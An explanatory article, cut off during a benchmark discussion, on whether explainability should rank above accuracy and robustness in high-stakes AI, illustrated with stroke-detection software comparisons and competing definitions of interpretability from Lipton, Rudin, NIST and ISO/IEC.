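# Explainability, accuracy and robustness in deployed AI: which should come first, and how explainability is defined and measured

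## What does it mean to rank explainability against accuracy and robustness?

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) models to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment, parole or a job interview. A model's accuracy is how often, or how closely, its outputs match the truth on cases outside its training data. Its robustness is how well that accuracy holds up when the inputs change or come from a different population. Its explainability is, broadly, a person's ability to learn why it gives the outputs it gives, though researchers dispute the term's exact meaning. They also dispute how often the three properties conflict. When nobody can follow the most accurate model, somebody has to decide which property comes first. The question arises for predictive models, which turn data about a case into a score or a label, and for language models, which write text. It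 matters most in high-stakes settings, where a wrong output can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, income or rights.

Stroke care is one such setting. In some strokes a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, and specialists can often remove it if doctors find it quickly. Many stroke centres already routinely use software that looks for the blockage on a scan, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Digital Technologies Across the Stroke Continuum*. Hospitals can choose between quite different designs. Ha, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection*, compared two of them on 176 patients with suspected stroke at a South Korean hospital. RAPID CTA uses a rule that compares the density of the blood vessels on the two sides of the brain and raises an alarm when one side falls too far below the other. JLK LVO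 is a set of neural networks trained on data from 2,045 patients, and it outputs a probability of blockage.

Two neuroradiologists judged that 53 of the 176 patients had a blocked artery. Each tool missed nine of them. The density rule raised 13 false alarms and the neural network raised five. Some of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the network. A doctor can state the density rule in one sentence and check whether it makes sense by looking at the scan, but nobody can do that with the network. The hospital has to decide whether a rule it can follow is worth eight more false alarms among the 123 patients without a blockage.

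### Measuring accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a tool flags. Both tools flagged 44 of 53, or 83%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom a tool does not flag. It was 110 of 123 (89%) for the density rule and 118 of 123 (96%) for the network. Overall accuracy is the share of all people, with or without the condition, whom a tool classifies correctly.

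Overall accuracy can mislead when few people have the condition. *Head-to-head comparison of commercial artificial intelligence solutions* (Schlossman, Ro and colleagues, 2022) compared an earlier version of the density software with a different neural network, CINA LVO, at a hospital in Irvine, California. Only 29 of the 253 scans in the main analysis showed a blockage. The network had much higher overall accuracy but missed more blockages. A program that called every scan clear would have been right 89% of the time, more often than the density software, but would have missed all 29 blockages. Two authors owned stock in the network's maker.

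| Comparison | Tool | Blockages missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues | Density rule | 9 of 53 | 13 of 123 | 83% | 89% | 88% |
| Ha and colleagues | JLK network | 9 of 53 | 5 of 123 | 83% | 96% | 92% |
| Schlossman and colleagues | Density rule | 3 of 29 | 32 of 224 | 90% | 86% | 86% |
| Schlossman and colleagues | CINA network | 7 of 29 | 4 of 224 | 76% | 98% | 96% |

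These figures also depend on a threshold that people choose. A model like the JLK network outputs a score, which counts as an alarm if it is above the threshold. Ha and colleagues used 0.5. When they lowered it to 0.07, sensitivity rose to 91% and specificity fell to 80%, so the network caught about four more blockages but also raised about 20 more false alarms. The density rule, with its own threshold set for the same sensitivity, had a specificity of 81%. The network therefore had an advantage over the readable rule only at some thresholds.

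The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Suppose three patients with a blockage score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and two patients without one score 0.5 and 0.1. The patient with the blockage has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Both tools in the Korean comparison had an AUC of 0.93, which is a fair summary of how well they rank patients but does not show the difference between 13 false alarms and five.

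### From the test set to the hospital

Developers usually report accuracy on a test set, cases they kept out of training. A hospital cares about accuracy on its own patients, and the two can differ widely. McLouth, Elstrott and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, tested the CINA network on 378 scans and found a sensitivity of 98.1% and a specificity of 98.2%. In the later comparison at Irvine, which had supplied some of the scans for that validation, sensitivity was 76%. The sample had only 29 blockages, so chance may explain part of the drop.

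Sensitivity fell further in Sweden, where Mellander, Hillal and colleagues (2023) tested the software on 400 patients. *Evaluation of CINA® LVO artificial intelligence software* reports that it caught 54% of the blockages in the group of arteries it is meant to cover. It caught 87% of those in the first segment of the middle cerebral artery, 13% in the near half of the next segment and none in the far half. Its developers had trained it on 566 blockages from a single American centre. Half of the Swedish patients were included because they had undergone clot removal, so the mix of blockages differed from that in an ordinary emergency department, and a different mix would have changed the overall sensitivity. Mellander and colleagues could not fully explain the low sensitivity. A meta-analysis of 11 studies of several such products, *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large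 Vessel Occlusion*, found a pooled sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%, with wide variation between studies.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The new patients may be older, the scanner may come from another manufacturer, or the condition may be rarer. When a condition is rarer, a smaller share of alarms is correct, even if the tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a tool has 98% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and 410 of 1,000 patients have a blockage, roughly the proportion in the CINA validation. The tool raises about 402 correct alarms and 12 false ones, so 97% of its alarms are correct. If only 110 of the 1,000 have a blockage, about the proportion at Irvine, it raises about 108 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so 86% are correct.

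Most shifts do less damage than the one in the Swedish example. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that tested a model both where its developers built it and elsewhere. Only six studies qualified. The median fall in AUC was about 0.03, but one neck-fracture detector's specificity fell from 94% to 70% on a group of older trauma patients, while its sensitivity barely changed. The paper also cites an earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which did worse on outside data.

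Robustness is the property that limits such losses. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Those circumstances include uses that nobody planned for, and NIST notes that robustness and accuracy can conflict. A readable rule does not guarantee robustness. The density software's sensitivity, for example, fell from 97% in its own validation study to 90% at Irvine, a smaller drop than the network's.

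### Interpretable models and explanations of opaque ones

An interpretable model is one that a person can understand by reading the model itself. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes two kinds of opaque model, or black box: those too complex for a person to follow and those kept secret by their owners. In the stroke software, the density tool works on a simple, public principle, but Schlossman and colleagues could not inspect its proprietary code. A simple principle also doesn't explain every error. An expert who reviewed the density rule's 13 false alarms in Korea found no plausible cause for five of them. At Irvine, however, reviewers could suggest a reason for all three blockages that the density tool missed, but for only two of the seven that the network missed.

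Rule lists and additive models are two forms of interpretable model. A rule list is a chain of if-then statements that the reader follows until one applies. Rudin gives an example that predicts arrest within two years for males aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences, and predicts no arrest for everyone else. An additive model gives each input its own curve or points and adds up the results, so a reader can see what each input contributes. The point scores that doctors calculate at the bedside are simple additive models. Rudin reproduces a similar score for the risk of rearrest, in which being 40 or older at release takes off one point, a total of zero means a risk of 26.9%, and a total of two means 73.1%.

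An opaque model needs a separate method to explain its outputs after training, and the result is called a post-hoc explanation. One common type is feature attribution, which scores each input by its influence on a single output. For a refused loan, it might give existing debt a large negative score and income a small positive one. A saliency map does something similar for images by highlighting the regions that most affected the output, but it doesn't show what the model did with them. Rudin gives the example of a husky picture for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

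A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the result. Rudin's example is a loan applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. This tells the applicant one way to get a different result, but little about how the model weighs everything else. A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to the outputs of an opaque one so that people can read it instead. The surrogate never matches the original perfectly, and if it agrees on 90% of cases, it explains the other 10% incorrectly.

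Language models add another form of explanation because they can write out reasons in ordinary sentences, before or after giving an answer. These reasons are easy to read and need no separate tool. But the model generates them just as it generates the answer, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether they describe the computation that produced the answer.

An interpretable model is its own explanation, but a post-hoc explanation is separate from the opaque model it describes and may misdescribe it. A hospital that asks for "an explainable system" could receive either, so a ranking of explainability against accuracy is incomplete until it specifies whether a post-hoc explanation is enough.

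### Four meanings of "prioritise"

The word "prioritise" is just as loose. In the strictest sense, prioritising explainability means that nobody may use a system without it, however accurate the system is. A committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the British parliament, took this position in 2018 for systems with a substantial impact on a person's life. McCarthy Tétrault's *To Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble*, a law firm's commentary, quotes the committee as wanting AI to remain intelligible "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy". The American Medical Association's policy is slightly less strict. As set out in the AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*, it treats explainable AI as the expected form in clinical use. Exceptions should be "rare and justified", and they still need data on safety and efficacy.

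Prioritising explainability can also mean setting a minimum level of it and then choosing the most accurate model that reaches that level. Explainability beyond the minimum does not count in a model's favour. This approach requires explainability to come in degrees. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports an exercise with members of the British public in which it did. One scenario offered three systems for diagnosing stroke: one with below-expert accuracy and a full explanation, one with expert-level accuracy and a partial explanation, and one with better-than-expert accuracy and no explanation. "Full" meant that a person could trace the reasoning from start to end, and "partial" that people knew which variables mattered but not how. If the minimum is a partial explanation, the second system is chosen. The organisers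 picked the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, and real products do not line up so neatly, as the stroke comparisons show. Accuracy can have a minimum too. NIST treats being valid and reliable as a necessary condition for trusting a system.

Another approach is to give explainability a weight and let it trade against accuracy. Rudin writes this down for rule lists and other logical models, where the method looks for the model that minimises

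error + λ × size.

Error is the share of training cases that the model gets wrong, size is the number of rules, and λ (lambda) is the amount of error one would accept to have one rule fewer. Suppose a list of three rules has an error of 33% and a list of ten rules has an error of 28%. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 0.36 and 0.38, and the short list is better because its total is lower. If λ is 0.005, the totals are 0.345 and 0.33, and the long list is better. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but someone still has to choose λ. NIST likewise says of trade-offs in general that measurement can show whether one exists and how large it is, but the decision about what to give up depends on the values at stake. The number of rules is also a crude measure of explainability, and it cannot be used to compare a rule list with a neural network.

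In the mildest version, explainability only breaks ties between equally accurate models. Rudin discusses such a mandate for certain high-stakes decisions: nobody could deploy a black box where an interpretable model with the same level of performance exists. In principle this sacrifices no accuracy, but someone has to decide what counts as the same level. The JLK network was right on 92% of the Korean patients and the density rule on 88%, but with 176 patients the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.118). One buyer could call that a tie, while another could object to eight unnecessary alarms.

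People who disagree about which property comes first can therefore still agree about what to buy. Imagine two members of a hospital committee with the Irvine figures in front of them. One puts explainability first and votes for the density tool because its rule fits in a sentence. The other puts accuracy first and regards one missed blockage as being as bad as ten false alarms. On that scale the density tool's three misses and 32 false alarms cost 62, while the network's seven misses and four false alarms cost 74, so the second member votes for the density tool as well. (The network would come out ahead only if a miss were worth fewer than seven false alarms.)

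On the Korean figures, the same two members could both choose the network. Each tool missed nine blockages, but the network raised five false alarms and the other tool 13, so the member who puts accuracy first prefers the network. The member who puts explainability first will agree if they use explainability only to break ties and don't consider this difference in false alarms a tie. A third member who also puts explainability first, but treats it as a requirement, would vote against the network in both hospitals.

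## How is explainability defined, and where do the definitions disagree?

The committee member who requires explainability rejects the stroke network because nobody can follow its calculations. Suppose the vendor adds a saliency map that highlights part of the scan whenever the network raises an alarm. Published definitions would disagree about whether the product is now explainable. In a joint specification on explainability, the standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) calls the definition, requirements and metrics of explainability "overloaded".

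The differences are easier to see on specific systems. Four will do:

- A decision tree of depth 4 asks at most four yes-or-no questions about a loan applicant before it predicts repayment or default. The whole tree has at most 15 questions and 16 end points.
- A logistic regression with 300 inputs multiplies each fact about the applicant by a weight, adds the 300 products and a constant to get a total s, and turns s into a probability of default, 1/(1 + e^(−s)).
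- An image network labels a brain scan and supplies a saliency map with each label.
- A language model recommends granting or refusing a loan and writes a paragraph of reasons.

### Definitions based on the model

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency, which is about how a model works, from post-hoc interpretability, which is about what other information people can get from it. Much later work uses these terms. Transparency has three forms, and a model can have one without the others.

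Simulatability means that a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The tree is simulatable because a prediction takes four comparisons. The regression would take 50 minutes per applicant at ten seconds an input. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective but argues that human capacity is too limited for the disagreement to matter much. The result also depends on whether one counts the size of the whole model or the work behind one prediction. A tree of depth 20 can have more than a million end points, yet each applicant goes through only 20 comparisons. Lipton denies that trees, rule lists or linear models are interpretable by nature, because a large enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

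Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The regression can meet this standard, because each weight describes how strongly one fact is associated with default. It fails if its inputs are anonymous codes or elaborate combinations of other variables. Even a readable weight can mislead, as in Lipton's example of flu vaccination. Suppose 800 of 1,000 old people are vaccinated, and 10% of them catch flu, against 15% of the other 200. Among 1,000 young people, 200 are vaccinated, and 2% of them catch flu, against 3% of the other 800. Vaccinated people do better in both groups, but when the groups are combined, 84 per 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, against 54 per 1,000 unvaccinated people. A model without age as an input therefore gives vaccination a weight that raises the predicted risk.

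Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to describe training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges on a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks. Later authors use the term differently. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), it refers to the procedure by which the finished model produces an output, such as finding the most similar past case and copying its label. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) also nests the three forms of transparency, so that every simulatable model is decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That does not follow from Lipton's definitions, because a three-line rule about unnamed variables is simulatable, since a reader can easily work it out by hand, but not decomposable, since its parts mean nothing to the reader.

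Rudin gives no all-purpose definition, because what makes a model interpretable depends on the field. Designers usually restrict an interpretable model's form, either to make it useful to someone or to fit what experts know. For example, they might not let the estimated risk of default fall as debt rises. For data in tables, Rudin considers having few elements a useful measure of interpretability, since people can hold only about seven in mind at once. Interpretable models range from those in which a reader can see how all the variables work together to those with a single light restriction. The tree is near the readable end of this range. The regression has a simple form but far too many inputs to take in together.

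In a 2021 article in *Science*, Babic and colleagues distinguish more sharply between interpretable and explainable AI. Interpretable AI uses a transparent function, as they are quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. Explainable AI adds after-the-fact rationales that are "not necessarily the actual reasons" for a prediction, according to a passage quoted in *The AI/ML Wars* (2022). By these definitions, the tree and the regression are interpretable, while the other two systems are only explainable, which is the less transparent kind.

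Mechanistic interpretability has the more ambitious goal of recovering the algorithm that a neural network has learned, by studying its internal parts and connections. A complete account would let a specialist state the steps from scan to label, though a patient might understand none of them. Neither a saliency map nor a paragraph of reasons provides such an account. Ten of the 15 practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reserved "interpretability" for knowledge of a model's internals, and they generally saw "explainability" as the broader word.

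### Definitions based on the reader

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as an "ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". The definition does not specify which human. They expect what counts as understandable to vary with the reader's expertise and the time available, and they want experiments to determine whether a given explanation works. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) presented this as a definition of explainability and later added a footnote saying that it was a definition of interpretability.

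Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably to mean the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out what people expect of an explanation, and drew several conclusions that most AI researchers had overlooked.

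People ask contrastive questions, meaning they want to know why one outcome happened and not another. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" and not "spider", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs, even though many six-legged animals are not beetles. A refused loan applicant may be asking "why refusal and not approval?" or "why me and not my neighbour?", and the answers can differ. People also expect a selection of one or two causes, not the complete set, so all 300 weights of the regression would make a poor explanation however accurate they were. Explanation is social, in that a good explainer adapts it to what the listener already believes. Miller adds that citing a cause generally satisfies people more than citing a probability.

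Some recent authors say explicitly that interpretability depends on the reader. *GFGE* (2026) defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account that makes it understandable. Two people may draw different meanings from the same display. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) reports a similar argument by Zhou and Danks, who hold that a model is interpretable only for a particular audience, such as engineers, users or the people its decisions affect.

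### Definitions in official standards

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), divides explainability into four requirements. "Explanation" requires a system to give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. "Meaningful" requires that the intended readers understand them. "Explanation accuracy" requires that they correctly reflect how the system reached its output, which is what faithfulness means here. "Knowledge limits" requires the system to operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

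The "explanation" principle sets no standard of quality, so a system can satisfy it with an explanation that is false and unintelligible. Phillips and colleagues rely on the other principles to rule that out, and they acknowledge that two of these are in tension. A detailed account may be faithful but too hard for most readers to follow, and shortening it to make it clear may leave out much of the process.

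ISO/IEC now define explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour", which makes the audience's comprehension part of the definition. Under their 2022 vocabulary, as the technology trade association ITI (2022) restates it, a system was instead explainable if it could express the important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand.

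The meaning of "reason" has also changed. In the draft that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025, a reason can be either a rationale, which is the information on which the system based its decision, or a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not that information affected the system. ITI interpreted the older definition as explaining why a system made a decision without arguing that the decision was the best one.

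### Four systems under each definition

Few of these authors judged these exact systems, so most of the verdicts below come from applying the wording of their definitions. The inputs to the tree and the regression are assumed to be ordinary facts such as income and debt.

| Definition | Depth-4 tree | Regression, 300 inputs | Image network, saliency map | Language model, written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
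| Lipton: simulatability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lipton: decomposability | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lipton: algorithmic transparency | Depends on training method | Yes | No | No |
| Lipton: post-hoc interpretability | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, if it serves a stated purpose | Yes, if they serve a stated purpose |
| Rudin: restricted form suited to the field | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Babic and colleagues | Interpretable | Interpretable | Explainable only | Explainable only |
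| Mechanistic: algorithm known | Yes, by reading it | Yes, by reading it | No | No |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Yes | Depends on reader | Open until tested | Open until tested |
| Miller | Yes | Only if someone selects a few causes | No, lacks a contrast | Right form, cause unknown |
| NIST: "explanation" principle alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NIST: all four principles | No check on knowledge limits | No check on knowledge limits | Faithfulness unproven | Faithfulness unproven |
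| ISO/IEC, with the draft's "reasons" | Yes | Depends on audience | Doubtful | Yes, if they justify the decision |

The tree fails only under the full set of NIST principles, because without an added check it will classify any applicant, including one unlike anybody in its training data. The definitions that concern the model's form disagree about whether the regression is explainable, and those that concern the reader disagree about whether the language model is.

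Classifying interpretability by model type can hide differences between models of the same type. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 interpretable methods, lists decision trees as simulatable and logistic regression as decomposable. These labels are useful for a family of methods, but a tree with a million leaves gets the same label as a tree with 16. The benchmark also uses tree size as a rough measure of interpretability, but reports that no consistent, objective measure works across different types of model.

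### Why the verdicts differ

Researchers disagree about whether the regression is explainable largely because they disagree about whether explainability is a property of the model or a relation between the model and its reader. A statistician can check 300 weights for odd signs and see which ones dominate, while an applicant may learn nothing from the same printout. If explainability is a property of the model, a vendor can establish it once, before the sale. If it is a relation, the vendor has to show it again for each audience, and a system can stop being explainable when its readers change. Secrecy complicates the matter further. The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes an "opaque box", whose structure nobody could read, from a "closed box", from which a program can get only outputs. A depth-4 tree that a bank keeps to itself is closed but not opaque, because the bank can read it even though the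 applicant cannot.

Definitions also differ on what an explanation should be about. Rudin notes that in machine learning an explanation is about how a model works, whereas in ordinary use it is often about how the world works. Lipton describes a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. Someone who reads "asthma lowers the risk" learns what the model does but may come to believe something false and dangerous about asthma. All the definitions in the table require, at most, an account of the model. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) reports Judea Pearl's stricter view that explaining requires a causal model of the environment, not just associations. On that view, none of the four systems is explainable as it stands, not even the tree, because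 all of them learned associations.

The definitions also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the model's general behaviour, and a local one covers a single output. The tree offers both, since the reader can study the whole diagram or follow one path. The regression does too, through its weights and through the 300 products for one applicant. The saliency map is only local, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. The language model's paragraph also covers only one recommendation. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people need local explanations to justify particular decisions and global ones to detect bias. A paragraph that satisfies an applicant may therefore be useless to an auditor checking whether the lender treats women and men alike.

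Some authors use separate terms to mark this difference. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) uses "interpretability" for a model's internal mechanics and "explainability" for an after-the-fact reason for a specific output. The paper argues that its system offers insight because the intermediate modules give justifications, but says it did not evaluate their quality. The system still counts as explainable under a definition that requires only some reason for each output.

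The disagreement with the largest practical consequences is whether a justification counts as an explanation. Suppose the language model refuses a loan and writes that the applicant's debts are high relative to income. That may be a good reason to refuse, but the applicant's postcode may have produced the refusal and the debts may have made no difference. In that case, for Miller, who distinguishes justification from explanation, the model's statement would justify the decision without explaining it. The statement would also fail NIST's test of explanation accuracy. Under the ISO/IEC draft, it would still be an explanation, because it expresses a justification in terms that humans can understand.

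One argument for the broader definition is that someone who wants to contest a refusal needs to know whether good grounds for it exist, and human decision-makers seldom offer more than that. Lipton notes that people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another, so humans are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense. But Lipton also warns that a developer who trains a system to give explanations that satisfy readers may end up with ones that are plausible but misleading. People give such explanations too, as when an admissions officer credits "leadership" for a choice that in fact reflected race.

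Definitions that mention trust are the most vulnerable to this problem. According to *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, Gilpin and colleagues count a model as explainable if it summarises the reasons for a network's behaviour, gains its users' trust or yields insight into the causes of its decisions. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) includes another definition, which gives the aim as making decisions "trusted and easily understandable by humans", but a persuasive false explanation could also achieve that aim.

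### What a ranking commits its supporters to

An organisation that uses all four systems might adopt the rule that explainability comes before accuracy. If it defines explainability as simulatability, it may keep only the tree. If it defines explainability as having a transparent function, it may keep the regression as well. If it uses NIST's "explanation" principle by itself, it keeps all four systems, and the rule has no effect.

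How much accuracy an organisation might give up also depends on the definition it uses. Lipton observes that post-hoc methods can interpret an opaque model without reducing its predictive performance. An organisation that accepts these methods can buy the most accurate system on the market and add an explanation afterwards, so it never has to choose between explainability and accuracy. One that insists on simulatability has to reject any system too large to work through by hand, even when that system is more accurate.

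Definitions also affect where explainability ends and robustness begins. Phillips and colleagues would want a bird classifier to report that it found no bird when given a picture of an apple. Most people would call this robustness, since the system was not built for such inputs. Anyone who adopts all four NIST principles and ranks explainability above robustness is therefore also ranking part of robustness first.

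Doshi-Velez and Kim would not apply a single ranking to every system. They see no need for explanations when errors have no significant consequences, or when people have studied a problem thoroughly enough in real use to trust an imperfect system. Their examples include postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They think explanations become necessary when nobody can fully specify what the system should do, as when a lender wants to avoid discrimination but cannot list every form it might take.

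Lipton asks researchers to choose a specific definition of interpretability before they claim that a model is interpretable. A purchasing rule that puts explainability first needs a definition just as much, because the rule has no definite meaning without one.

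## Does an explainable model have to be less accurate?

In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme on explainable AI and illustrated it with a chart on which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises. Rudin points out that the chart is not based on data. Its axes have no units, and nobody could say which algorithms would produce the curve. Comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018, for example, would not be a fair test of interpretable models.

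In measured comparisons, interpretable models are less accurate than opaque ones, but the size of the gap depends on the type of data and on which opaque model is used for comparison. In classification on tabular data, good interpretable models are nearly as accurate as boosted trees, for years the standard opaque method, but they trail a newer kind of opaque model by much more. No interpretable model is competitive on speech or free text.

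### What the two sides claim

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must necessarily be traded off against interpretability. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) criticise Rudin's reasoning in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, but the trade-off they describe is limited to some real-world tasks, for which raising a model's performance necessarily lowers its explainability. Both claims can be true, and they conflict only over how common such tasks are and whether any involve high-stakes decisions.

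A simple inequality explains why the question is about size. Let F be all the models one could use and S the interpretable ones among them, and let L(f) be the error of model f on new cases. Since S is part of F,

lowest L in F ≤ lowest L in S.

The best explainable model can't be more accurate than the best model of any kind, but it may be equally accurate. In practice, people have to choose the model that looks best on a limited sample, and a very flexible model can fit the sample's noise. With a few hundred rows of data, searching only simple models may therefore produce a more accurate model than searching all models.

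### The Rashomon argument

Rudin's general reason to expect a small gap concerns the number of good models. If f* is the most accurate model in F, and ε (epsilon) is a small margin of error, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

If the best model is wrong on 30% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 31%. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

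The argument starts from the fact that data are finite. A test on 1,000 cases measures a 30% error rate to within about 2.8 points either way, so it often cannot separate models that differ by one point. Many models will therefore be close to the best, and Rudin suspects that they often work quite differently from one another. As evidence, Rudin notes that random forests, neural networks and other methods frequently perform about equally well on the same dataset, although their mathematical forms have little in common. A large and varied set of good models probably includes some that a simpler function can approximate well. If so, the simpler function is nearly as accurate as f* and belongs to the set, which therefore probably contains a model that is both accurate and readable.

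Rudin's "probably" is an important qualification. Crook and colleagues object that her argument assumes, without justification, that Rashomon sets are usually large and that large ones contain simple models. Either assumption could be wrong. The set is small in a field where only a few intricate models predict well, and a large set can still lack variety. For example, tiny changes to the weights of one neural network produce many models that make the same predictions, none easier to read than the original.

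Crook and colleagues also worry, as Lipton does, that a decision tree may be too large to follow by the time its error is within ε of the best. A larger ε makes it easier to find a readable model in the set, but the user may lose up to ε in accuracy.

Even when a suitable model exists, it can be hard to find. Finding the best decision tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Rudin accepts this but argues that good algorithms often succeed in practice. One of them, CORELS, searches for the rule list with the lowest combined penalty for errors and length. On a dataset of criminal records from Broward County, Florida, it took under a minute to find the best list and prove that no other was better.

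Rudin admits that interpretable models can also take a lot of expert work and that many organisations have no analysts trained to build them. Crook and colleagues therefore treat development time as a third quantity in the trade-off, alongside performance and explainability. A team with a fixed amount of time may have to give up some performance to get more explainability, or the reverse, but extra time can improve both. Crook and colleagues also want comparisons to be fair, so if an interpretable model gets six months of expert attention, the opaque model should get six months too, including time spent studying its inner workings.

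### Cases in which the gap disappeared

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It is based on more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. As an example of an interpretable model, Rudin gives a three-rule list from CORELS that uses only age, sex and the number of prior offences. The two have similar true and false positive rates on the Broward County data, and Rudin calls them equally accurate.

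This is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about complex models in general. Experts, rather than a machine-learning algorithm, designed COMPAS, and Rudin says that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that secrecy and 130 factors did not make COMPAS more accurate. Two earlier studies are more relevant to machine learning. Rudin cites them as finding that standard and interpretable methods predict reoffending about equally well across many definitions of reoffending and many types of crime.

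The long questionnaire also gives staff more chances to make typing errors, a problem that a test on clean data would miss. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, with 130 entries and about 3% with three. Not every mistake changes the score, but Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes determined bail decisions.

Rudin gives two more cases, from credit and electricity. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead, and it won a prize. Interpretable and black-box models performed equally well on the data. In New York City, Rudin helped to predict electrical grid failures from repair notes, inspection reports and cable records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of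 the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models' results exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and fixing these improved predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. In the end, the most accurate models were small and had meaningful inputs.

In the New York case, being able to read the model made it more accurate, which reverses the trade-off. The demand for equal effort also matters most here, because an opaque model fitted to the corrected data might have done as well or better. These examples are not a random sample either, since Rudin's own teams built CORELS, the winning credit model and the grid models.

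### What a large benchmark shows

A benchmark that runs many methods on the same datasets is less open to selective choice. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept the 51 that met their standards, mainly that each had a real prediction task and between 500 and 250,000 training rows. The task is to predict a category in 38 of these datasets and a number in the other 13. They tried up to 201 settings of each method, chose the best by cross-validation, and also combined several settings into an averaged ensemble.

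The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the most accurate interpretable method in the original comparison. It is an additive model that can also include terms for pairs of inputs. Linear models serve as a baseline. The opaque models include LightGBM and XGBoost, which build boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it.

Since the benchmark began, tabular foundation models have overtaken both. A developer trains such a network once, usually on artificial tables. The network then takes in a new table's labelled and unlabelled rows and predicts the missing labels in a single pass, with no further training. These networks have tens or hundreds of millions of parameters, and an auditor has no fitted model of the particular table to examine, because the weights are the same for every table.

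TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. If one method's rating is d points above another's, its expected chance of winning on a dataset is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 400 Elo points means ten expected wins for every loss, a win rate of 91%. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition. Elo measures how often a method wins, but not by how much, so a method that always wins by a tiny margin gets a very high rating.

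Improvability measures the size of the gap as the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the given method's, averaged over datasets, so lower is better. Suppose one model has an AUC of 0.90 and the best model has 0.92, a difference of two points. If error is the distance from a perfect score of 1, the first model's error is 0.10 and the best model's is 0.08, so the first model's improvability is 20%. Out of 10,000 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the first model ranks 1,000 the wrong way round and the best model 800. The same gap can be quoted as two points to play down the trade-off or as 20% to stress it.

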